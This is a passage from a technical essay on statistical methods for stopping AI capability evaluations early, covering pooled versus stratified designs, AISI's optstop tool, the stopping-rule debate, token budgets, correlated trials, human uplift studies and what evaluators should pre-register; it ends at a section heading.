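Their simple implementation tests only a few hundred possible scores, and they warn that it isn't strictly valid in general because the true score may lie between two of the tested values. Most of the simulated intervals reached the target coverage and a few fell slightly short, but each setting had 16 runs, so a single miss lowers coverage to 94%.

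An evaluator who only wants an interval of a certain width can usually use ordinary confidence intervals, but these can fail badly in small samples. For example, if a model answers its first 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width.

### Fixing the target before the design

Before choosing a method, the evaluator has to decide which average to estimate. On a benchmark with 57 subjects, the evaluator could weight all subjects equally, weight all questions equally, or give more weight to the subjects that matter most to a particular user.

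*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two designs for this kind of benchmark. In the pooled design, the evaluator sets the weights in advance, draws subjects in proportion to them and keeps one confidence sequence for the overall result. In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a separate confidence sequence for every subject and combines them. The stratified design requires more testing, but the evaluator can report each subject separately and change the weights afterwards.

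Hait replayed data from PromptEval, which recorded 15 language models' answers to MMLU, a 57-subject test, under 100 prompt templates. The replay compared the two leading models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. In each paired trial, both models answered the same question with the same template, and testing stopped when the interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Target | Llama's lead | Pooled: median paired trials | Best stratified: median paired trials |
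|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per subject | 9.8 points | 305 | 30,385 |
| Equal weight per question | 10.7 points | 305 | 23,985 |
| Double weight for science and mathematics | 10.5 points | 305 | 27,585 |

The stratified design needs so many trials because it spreads them over 57 intervals and then adds up the intervals' uncertainty. If all the subjects are alike, this alone requires 57 times as many trials. To keep all the intervals correct at once, the evaluator also has to divide the 5% error limit by 57, which roughly doubles the number of trials. Together, these suggest a factor of about 120, and in the replay it was between 79 and 100.

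The choice of design mattered far more than how the evaluator divided trials among subjects. Within the stratified design, changing that division saved at most 28% of trials. In the pooled design, a sampling plan meant to reduce the variance raised the median number of trials from 305 to 405. The same kind of plan saved trials in a simulation with four groups, so such plans don't reliably help.

An evaluator with several targets can specify them all in advance and use one stream of trials for all of them. Hait reports how many trials are needed to reach progressively stronger conclusions about the same two models.

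| Conclusion | Median paired trials |
|---|---|
| Llama is better under one chosen target | 185–205 |
| Llama is better under all three targets | 285 |
| An interval for its lead under each target | 445 |
| An interval for its lead in each subject | about 24,000–30,000 |

The second conclusion needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that none is needed when a release depends on clearing every capability. The figures of 285 and 445 are somewhat optimistic because Hait chose the sampling plans using the full data.

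The 99% saving is also specific to this comparison. Hait deliberately used a conservative stratified method, and notes that Spertus, Sridhar and Stark have a sharper one for evaluators who sample by subject but need only the overall average. The replay did not include their method. The two models were about ten points apart, and Hait picked them after seeing the full ranking.

The evaluator has to choose the target before testing because a pooled test collects too little data to answer a different question later. With 305 paired trials, each subject gets about five. Llama's lead varied from 0.3 points in one subject to 32 in another, and a test of that size couldn't have shown whether Llama was behind in any subject. An evaluator who needs to know that should collect enough data for the subject intervals or search for a weak subgroup, as Zhou and colleagues do.

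## The UK AI Security Institute's tool for stopping evaluations early

Evaluators often run every item in a benchmark several times, because a model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that a fixed number of repetitions can waste trials on estimates that are already precise and use up the budget before harder cases are settled. The Institute's free program, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. IBM's precision rule also does this, but optstop uses Bayesian credible intervals and doesn't widen them to allow for repeated looks at the data.

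### Trials, items and groups

In Pilditch's paper on optstop, trials are nested within items, and items within groups that the evaluator defines. A group is usually one model on one task, but the evaluator can divide it further, for example by difficulty. Testing stops independently for each group.

For pass/fail scores, optstop assumes that every item has its own success rate:

log odds of passing item i = μ + σzᵢ

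Here μ is the typical level for the group, σ measures how much the items differ, and zᵢ is item i's position in a standard normal distribution. The program estimates all of these together. An item with two trials gets an estimate close to the group's average, while an item with ten trials gets one closer to its own results. The default prior for μ centres on a success rate of 50%, with about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. An evaluator can centre it on an earlier result instead, and Pilditch expects data from 10 to 20 items to outweigh a poorly centred prior.

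The evaluator sets two width thresholds, one for when to stop repeating a single item and one for when to stop the whole group. By default, optstop compares them with the width of a 97% credible interval. Pilditch's main experiment used a threshold of 5 percentage points (±2.5).

A single item can't reach that threshold in an ordinary pass/fail test. Under optstop's formula for items, ten passes in ten trials leave an interval about 25 points wide, and it takes 58 identical results to bring the width below 5 points. Unless the evaluator sets a looser threshold for items, the group threshold triggers nearly all early stops.

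### How many trials a 5-point interval takes

If the trials were independent, an evaluator could calculate the length of the test by hand. A 97% interval extends 2.17 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so an interval of width w takes

n = 4 × 2.17² × p(1 − p) / w²

trials, where p is the success rate. For a width of 0.05, this gives 1,884 trials at a success rate of 50% and 358 at 5%.

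In Pilditch's experiment, optstop needed only 815 trials at a success rate of about 50% and 318 at about 5%, mainly because it estimates the average success rate on the items it has tried. If a model always passes some items and always fails the rest, a few repetitions determine its score on those items almost exactly.

To estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, an evaluator also has to allow for luck in which items the benchmark contains. With 198 all-or-nothing items and a 50% success rate, that luck alone gives an interval of about ±8 points, and repeating the items doesn't narrow it.

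### Stopping when the interval has almost ceased to shrink

The second rule is a fallback for groups that would take too long to reach the width threshold. At each check, optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths (15 by default). It stops the test if the line is nearly flat and the widths have not started to fall faster.

AISI explains this rule by saying that the evaluator can learn nothing more from the data once the interval has stopped changing, which is too strong for pass/fail scores. The interval's width falls in proportion to 1/√n, so it keeps shrinking as trials are added, and halving it takes four times as many trials. When the width appears to level off, the next few trials would add little, but the estimate can still be imprecise.

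Pilditch tested the rule on simulated data with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. All nine tests stopped after 19–25% of their trials, whether the target width was 5 points, 1 point or half a point. At a success rate of 50%, an interval half a point wide would require about 188,000 independent trials, so some of these tests stopped far short of the requested precision.

The default limit is much safer than the looser one. With a check every ten trials and a success rate of 50%, the formula above suggests that the looser limit ends a test after about 500 trials, when the interval is still 10 points wide, and the default ends it after about 10,000, when the interval is 2 points wide. With the default limit, the rule would not have ended any test in the main experiment. An evaluator who relaxes the limit should report the final interval width as well as the score.

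### Extra caution below 1%

A run of early failures can end a test that stops once its interval is narrow enough, and a model with a 2% success rate fails 58 trials in a row 31% of the time. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, the actual width must be under 1 point, which raises the number of independent trials needed at a 1% success rate from about 75 to about 1,865.

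No model in the main experiment had a success rate below 1%, so Pilditch tested the caution separately on simulated data. The success rate was set at 1%, and the simulated trials happened to contain 0.65% successes. Without the caution, the test stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the 0.65% in the data. With it, the test ran for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 available trials and made the estimate only slightly more accurate.

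However, this test applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so the default may well have let the test stop there. Under the default, a model that truly succeeds 2% of the time gets no extra caution once its estimate is accurate, and needs only about 150 independent trials for a 5-point interval.

The program also never estimates an item's success rate below 0.25%, so it can't show that a group's rate is lower than that. To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator would do better to use the tests for zero or few successes described earlier, which limit the chance of ruling it out wrongly.

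### The nine conditions

Pilditch's main experiment had nine conditions, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. In the three pass/fail conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed about 5% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-4o passed about half of GPQA Diamond and 83% of MMLU. The other six conditions used WritingBench, a test of writing scored from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, with a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to produce low, middling and high scores.

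Each condition had 200 items, or 198 for GPQA Diamond, and the model tried each item ten times. All the tests ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped them.

The stopping point depends only on the results so far, so the last two columns can show what optstop would have saved if the evaluator had planned fewer repetitions.

| Score and level | Would stop after | Saved, ten repetitions | Saved, five | Saved, two |
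|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, low | 318 trials | 84% | 68% | 20% |
| Pass/fail, middle | 815 | 59% | 18% | 0% |
| Pass/fail, high | about 460 | 77% | 54% | 0% |
| Rubric category, low | about 490 | 75% | 51% | 0% |
| Rubric category, middle | 857 | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| Rubric category, high | 152 | 92% | 85% | 62% |
| Continuous, low | 54 | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| Continuous, middle | 142 | 93% | 86% | 64% |
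| Continuous, high | 100 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The average saving is 81% with ten repetitions, about 62% with five and about 34% with two. AISI notes that designs with fewer trials may save less, but that cutting even a few is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive. The money saved could pay for longer attempts, since AISI has found that fixed budgets can understate what agents can do.

On average, the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.022.

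A fixed test of the same length would have been about as accurate. Pilditch drew random samples of the full results, and their average scores at optstop's stopping points were within 0.017 of the full score for pass/fail tests and within 0.003 for continuous ones. Most of the saving therefore comes from dropping unnecessary repetitions. Optstop is useful because the evaluator doesn't have to know beforehand how many repetitions are needed.

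Rubric scores need care because optstop tracks the most common category, while evaluators usually report the average. When Pilditch replayed each rubric test in 15 random orders, optstop's interval contained the full run's average in only 13 of 45 cases. For pass/fail and continuous scores, it did in all 90 cases.

### What the equivalence test covers

Pilditch also tested whether early stopping changed the scores systematically. For each item tried before the stopping point, he compared the average score in the shortened test with the average in the full test. He counted a condition as equivalent if the 94% credible interval for the mean difference lay within ±0.02, or within ±0.1 on the 0–10 rubric scale.

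Six conditions met this standard and three were undecided.

| Undecided condition | Mean difference (full minus shortened) | 94% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, low | +0.007 | −0.010 to +0.025 | ±0.02 |
| Pass/fail, middle | −0.011 | −0.029 to +0.007 | ±0.02 |
| Rubric category, high | −0.059 (0–10 scale) | −0.114 to −0.001 | ±0.10 |

The two pass/fail conditions were undecided because individual passes and failures are noisy. Both would have qualified with a margin of ±0.05. The rubric condition had a stricter margin of 1% of its scale, and would have qualified at the 2% used for pass/fail and continuous scores.

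Pilditch then pooled all nine conditions. The estimated overall effect was +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003, and after pooling, all nine conditions counted as equivalent. But a pooled estimate gives most weight to the most precise results, and the three pass/fail conditions make up only about 5% of the weight here. The pooled figure is therefore good evidence about rubric and continuous scores but little evidence about pass/fail tests.

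The comparison also leaves out items that the shortened test never reached. In the low continuous condition, optstop would have stopped with 146 of the 200 items untried. The average score change of 0.006 includes the effect of skipping items, so it better indicates how much a reported score might change.

In a separate simulation, Pilditch tested whether the intervals contain the true success rate. He drew items at random from a larger population and tried each one ten times. Intervals labelled 94% contained the population's success rate only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to limited samples and to the indirect link between the items and the population.

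The size of the shortfall fits the earlier point about luck in the choice of items. In this simulation, the choice of items added as much variance as the ten trials on each item. Leaving out half the variance makes an interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, which reduces 94% coverage to about 82%. The interval is therefore more reliable for the model's performance on the benchmark's own items than for its wider ability.

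### Whether the stopping rule affects the evidence

Pilditch uses the stopping rule principle to justify checking results repeatedly without widening the intervals. Under this principle, which George Barnard proposed in the 1940s, the reason for stopping doesn't affect what the data show. If a model passes s of n trials in a particular order, the probability of those results is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where p is its success rate. The stopping rule determines whether testing ends after those trials, but it doesn't change this expression. According to the likelihood principle, the expression contains all the evidence the trials provide about p. A Bayesian who combines it with a prior reaches the same conclusion under any stopping rule.

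Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, defend this view with the example of a scientist who has 100 measurements and a z of 2. If the scientist meant to stop there, the result is significant at the 5% level. If the scientist would have taken another 100 after a disappointing result, the threshold at each look is 2.18, and the same data are not significant. Suppose the scientist takes the second batch, z reaches 2.2, and a third batch would have depended on a grant. The scientist then has to find out whether the grant was renewed before claiming significance. Berger and Wolpert find it hard to accept that evidence could depend on such plans.

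Peter Armitage took the opposite side in a 1959 discussion published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but thought this counted against them. An experimenter who stops once the data depart far enough from the hypothesis will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the stopping rule. Armitage asked whether such an experimenter could be sure of misleading a Bayesian too.

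Leonard Savage replied that this was impossible. Suppose an urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, and the experimenter draws with replacement until the evidence favours "mostly red" by more than ten to one. This requires three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 27. By the same reasoning as Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising the odds of a false hypothesis tenfold is at most one in ten.

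But when the unknown quantity can take any value in a range, Savage's limit applies only on average over the prior. He conceded that if the true value is very slightly below zero, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is above zero. He didn't think this was a serious problem, because that Bayesian had been confident from the start that the value was not so close to zero. David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the question.

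According to *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), Cox later wrote that the example of an experimenter who samples until the result looks significant is enough to refute the likelihood principle. Allan Birnbaum, who had derived the principle in 1962 from two more widely accepted ones, eventually rejected it because it gives no control over the probability of error.

Both sides make concessions. Barnard said in 1959 that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing among stated hypotheses, but matters when checking data against a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. Berger and Wolpert accept that the stopping rule matters when choosing a design, and say that a Bayesian's stated accuracy is correct in the long run if the prior is correct. On the other side, *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) points out that statisticians who care about error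 rates regularly use sequential trials, provided they account for the repeated looks at the data. Backe takes a middle position in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, arguing that the stopping rule helps show how reliable a planned experiment will be.

In practice, few users choose a prior that describes what they believe. In simulations that draw the true value from the prior, a hypothesis with posterior odds of ten to one is true about ten times in eleven, even with early stopping. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show that this can fail with default priors if the true value is fixed instead. They conclude that users are fully protected from this problem only if their prior represents their beliefs well enough to bet on.

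Optstop's prior, centred on 50%, is a default of this kind. Pilditch also acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly apply to the single-item formula, because that formula's prior depends on the data. The dispute matters less for optstop than for a test that stops on a favourable result, except when the success rate is near zero. A regulator who wants a limit on wrong clearances should ask the evaluator to simulate the whole procedure with a model exactly at the threshold and report how often the procedure clears that model.

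### Choosing items by difficulty

Optstop mainly saves repetitions, while adaptive item choice saves items. The idea comes from computerised exams, which give harder questions to candidates who answer well. In the standard model, the chance of passing an item is

1 / (1 + exp[−a(ability − difficulty)])

where a measures how sharply items separate strong models from weak ones. An item that a model passes half the time gives about five times as much information about its ability as one that it passes 95% of the time. The program therefore picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats.

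*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that this approach can reduce the number of items needed by up to 90%, and that 41 items from HellaSwag were enough to approximate the ability estimate from the whole set. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the approach from right-or-wrong answers to continuous scores, such as ratings of summaries and translations. Their program ranks several models at once and stops when it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair or when the budget runs out. It reports unresolved pairs as ties.

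In tests on five benchmarks, the tool ranked four models at a time using about 2% of the items. It put about 87% of pairs in the same order as the full benchmark, compared with 81% for random items at the same cost. The orders it marked as confident were right 99% of the time, but it reported 51% of pairs as ties, while only 26% were ties on the full benchmark. It used so few items partly because its budget was capped at the cost of 20 items per model. Without that cap, the stopping rule would typically have needed 30 to 100.

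The program needs an estimate of each item's difficulty before it can choose items. Balkır and colleagues estimated difficulty from full runs of 17 models at four randomness settings, or 68 runs in all. Each later evaluation saves about 98% of a full run, so the savings exceed the initial 68 runs after about 70 evaluations. A new benchmark has no earlier runs from which to estimate difficulty, and evaluators may never have 70 models to test for a dangerous capability.

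The difficulty estimates can also be misleading when a new model differs from the models used to produce them. Balkır and colleagues estimated difficulty using OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked three models from other families. On both versions of TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, a fixed set of the most informative items ranked the three in roughly reverse order. Choosing items adaptively gave much better but still imperfect rankings.

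Optstop needs no difficulty estimates, so it can be used on a new benchmark. But an evaluator who already has these estimates and only wants to rank models will usually need far fewer trials if they choose items adaptively. Developers could train a model on the items that an adaptive test tends to select. Balkır and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by regularly updating the items and their difficulty estimates.

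### Checking the savings before relying on them

AISI recommends introducing optstop in three steps. The evaluator first runs it on the results of a finished evaluation and checks that the shortened scores match the full ones. The evaluator then runs a new evaluation in shadow mode, which means running it to its full length, as Pilditch did for the nine conditions. The evaluator switches on live stopping only if the shadow results are satisfactory.

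In a live test, Inspect calls the stopping program before each trial to determine whether to skip that trial. According to Inspect's documentation page *Early Stopping*, the log lists every item stopped early and can include a reason for each, so that others can audit the decisions.

Live tests may stop slightly later than shadow mode predicts. In one of Pilditch's tests, shadow mode gave a stopping point of 247 trials, but the live run ended after 259 because some trials were already under way.

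A shadow run uses as many resources as a full evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator will run similar tests again. It checks the settings for only one model on one benchmark. If the next model succeeds much less often, the test may stop at a different point and miss successes that a full run would have found. After switching to live stopping, an evaluator could still run occasional full tests, especially when a new model's early results differ from those of the models used for the check.

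## When an evaluation should not stop early

A stopping rule determines how many trials to run, but it doesn't ensure that they are the right trials. A test can satisfy its rule and still give a misleading result if the model has poor tools or people later use the result for another purpose. In other cases the result is sound, but stopping early saves almost nothing.

### Failures caused by weak tools or small budgets

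Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. More trials can't correct for weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common software flaw) in one benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. If the first figure had come from 200 independent trials, its 95% interval would have run from about 3% to 9%. Another thousand trials with the original tools would have narrowed that interval but left the estimate far too low.

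A limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, can have the same effect. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million per attempt could have recorded 59 straight failures and put the success rate below 5% with 95% confidence. That would be correct for 10 million tokens, but it would not show what an attacker could do with more.

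*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much such limits matter. In AISI's main experiment, six models released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted tasks from five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of those attempts it learned whether each answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual token budget (the upper end, where published tests vary) to the study's budget.

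| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

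The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, part of the gain came from extra guesses, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less realistic for questions that only an expert could check.

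The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published tests already allow many tokens. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, the usual budget seems adequate, at least with these tools.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a token limit that was adequate for last year's models may understate what this year's can do. An evaluator can check by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. On a suite of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models they tested were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

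### Long attempts and many attempts

Suppose a task takes at least 10 million tokens, and a model solves it half the time with 50 million. Sixty attempts of 2.5 million tokens would all fail, while three attempts of 50 million, which use the same total, would include at least one success 87.5% of the time. In practice, models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

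McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Below about 9 million total tokens, one long attempt did better on FrontierMath. Three of the six models did better with one long attempt even at the full budget.

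An evaluator should therefore use a pilot to choose the budget for each attempt before applying a stopping rule to the number of attempts. The evaluator can still reasonably end an attempt that has stopped making progress. AISI's researchers did so when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the tests without feedback, at least 92% of attempts ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens instead. If many attempts reach the token limit, the evaluator has good reason to raise it before running more.

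A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults, which people can fix by hand in a small study but not across hundreds of tasks. When the question is whether a model can do something at all, a few supervised attempts may be better evidence than a long automated run.

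### Repeated trials of the same items

The first section described a model that always passes or always fails a given item, so that repeated trials add nothing. Real models are usually less extreme, and a standard formula gives the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per item and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same item, which equals the share of variation in results that comes from differences between items. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

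Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 items ten times, and the correlation between trials of the same item, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 trials give about as much information as 364 independent ones. Spreading the same number of trials over more items would increase the effective sample size considerably.

| Items | Trials per item | Equivalent independent trials |
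|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,333 |
| 400 | 5 | 667 |
| 200 | 10 | 364 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants with tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests research across several documents. The correlation also varies by model. On GAIA's hardest level it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, so a figure from an older model may not apply to a newer one.

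Ignoring the correlation between attempts at the same task is particularly dangerous when clearing a model. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the tasks of a certain dangerous kind and never solves the rest. It has a 4.6% chance of recording no successes if it attempts 60 different tasks once each, but a 74% chance if it attempts six tasks ten times each.

As with optstop, luck in the choice of items matters only when estimating performance on other items of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call such performance generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For performance on the 200 items themselves, the 2,000 trials in the example give about as precise an estimate as 4,000 independent trials would.

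To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator should try every available item once before repeating any, and count items instead of trials when deciding whether to stop. If the items run out before the stopping rule is met, writing new ones will help more than repeating old ones.

AI graders have the same problem, because repeated ratings from one grader are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from the same grader. On one benchmark, the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the grader and the prompt. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, an unlimited number of them is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ratings, or two when ρ is 0.5. A different grader, or a human check on a sample, is likely to reveal more than further ratings from the same grader.

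### Tests that change along the way

If a benchmark runs from easy items to hard ones and the evaluator can't shuffle it, the test should run to the end. Otherwise, the evaluator can divide the items into easy and hard groups and apply the stopping rule to each, as Pilditch suggests.

Running many attempts at once can also bias the order of results. In AISI's tests with feedback, an attempt ended at its first correct answer, while a failing one could run much longer. An evaluator who counts results as they arrive may therefore see too many successes at first. Counting them in the order the attempts began avoids this but requires waiting for slow attempts.

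Running the full test doesn't help if the model changes partway through. Suppose it passes 40% of items before an update at the halfway point and 60% afterwards. The full run gives 50%, which is neither version's pass rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. If the provider changes it anyway, the evaluator should start again. A change of grader is easier to fix, because the evaluator can keep the answers and rescore them all with one version of the grader.

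Every statistical guarantee, sequential or not, also assumes that the model behaves after testing as it did during it.

### Questions that come later

Evaluators often reuse results, and a later use may need more trials than the original question did. In the first section's example, 45 passes in 50 trials were enough to settle whether a model succeeds more than half the time. But if that model's true success rate is 90% and the next model's is 95%, showing that the next model is better would take about 435 trials of each for 80% power. Scores from tests that stopped on success also tend to be too high, which makes them a poor baseline for trends.

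A trend can be wrong even when every score in it is precise. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The models had 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The estimated task length for the current best models rises from about 2 hours to 14.

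If the evaluator records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, they can use a run with a large budget to estimate the results for a smaller one, but they can't extend the results of a small-budget run to a larger budget in the same way.

Subgroups need far more data than the overall score, as the comparison of Llama and Mixtral by subject showed. An evaluator who expects questions about particular subjects should set a stopping rule for each subject.

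A regulator might also lower a threshold after the test, say from 5% to 1%. An evaluator who cleared a model after 72 straight failures has shown only that its success rate is below about 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take another 227 failures in a row. The first 72 still count, because a model with a 1% success rate has less than a 5% chance of failing all 299 trials, however the evaluator divides them. But if the model succeeds in any trial, an evaluator who keeps testing until the rate looks low enough is peeking.

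Evaluators can make an evaluation easier to reuse by publishing the result for every item and an interval adjusted for their interim looks at the data. The interval is valid for any threshold, including one chosen afterwards, while a verdict of "passed" applies only to the original threshold.

### Trials with human participants

Interim looks save little in an uplift study if everyone starts together and the outcomes arrive at the end.

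*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports what Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe as the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. They randomized 153 novices in a single batch to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

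The paper's statistical methods specify a fixed sample size and mention no interim analysis. Other published studies seem similar. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates their methods, listing a descriptive comparison for a laboratory pilot with ten people and a mixed-effects model for a computer-based study with 57. Neither is a sequential method, although the short table entries may leave out interim analyses.

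An interim analysis after four weeks would have come too late to save the cost of recruiting, training and equipping the participants. It might also have exaggerated the advantage of people with AI, because they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Stopping for futility would have lost the later weeks' evidence of how far people got even when they didn't finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

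Hong and colleagues could have recruited people in successive batches and looked at the results after each. But two batches would have taken 16 weeks instead of eight, and the models would have kept changing. Even in eight weeks, the AI group gained access to two new models.

This trial needed more data than planned. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which required 75 people per group for 90% power. The observed rate without AI was only 6.6%, and detecting a doubling of that rate with the same power would take about 350 people per group. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies to get more realistic estimates beforehand.

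Small samples are a wider problem in this field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people with AI access as a starting point for detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, researchers would have a 37% chance of seeing no cases. They would need 299 people to bring that chance below 5%.

Larger savings may come from deciding which models need a human trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that repeating full studies too often could stall evaluation, since each can take months. It proposes predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set level. That is sensible, but the prediction has to be fitted to uplift results from earlier models, and few good results exist so far.

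### Tests that cost more to build than to run

Suppose a simulated company network costs $200,000 to build and each attempt costs $200. Stopping after two attempts instead of 12 saves $2,000, or 1% of the total. The other ten attempts are worth running because they provide evidence of how reliably the model succeeds at little extra cost. If the evaluator reuses the network for 50 models, the building cost falls to $4,000 per model, and stopping after two attempts saves 31% of the total for each model.

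More attempts on one network can show how well a model does on that network, but not whether it could break into another. If the evaluator has money left, they may learn far more from a second network than from a hundred more attempts on the first.

### What to fix beforehand and report

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. For a test that can stop early, the evaluator should record at least the following.

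| | Fix before testing | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The success rates or scores that the test must tell apart | Any change, and what the evaluator had seen when making it |
| Error limits | The accepted chance of each wrong verdict, and any correction for several tests | The error rates of the whole procedure |
| Looks | Their timing, or a method that allows continuous checking | Every look, including informal ones |
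| Maximum length | The number of trials, and the verdict if neither limit is reached | The number used, and whether the test reached the maximum |
| Conditions | Model version, prompts, tools, and limits on tokens and time | How many attempts hit those limits |
| Unfinished runs | How to count crashes, timeouts and dropouts | The number of each, and whether counting them differently changes the verdict |

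*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, includes submitting the plan to a time-stamped public or private record before testing, so that others can check what changed. Some plans for testing dangerous capabilities are too sensitive to publish. For those, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register and review the methods before data collection.

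Changing a plan can be legitimate. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the yield required for success in the last core task to a fifth of the original figure. They didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favor either group. They also reported the change and when they made it. An evaluator who moves a threshold after seeing a model's score could choose one that produces the result they want.

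The way evaluators count unfinished runs can change the conclusion. In the cell-growing task, the p-value for the AI group's advantage was 0.059 when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out or attended too few sessions as a failure, and 0.025 when they excluded those people. Conventions also differ between tests of models. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as failures, while McFadyen and colleagues repeated any attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. Either convention can be reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

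The report should also include tests that the evaluator abandoned and restarted, because each restart is another chance of a wrong verdict, as is each resubmission to Fishtest.

### When the decision is urgent

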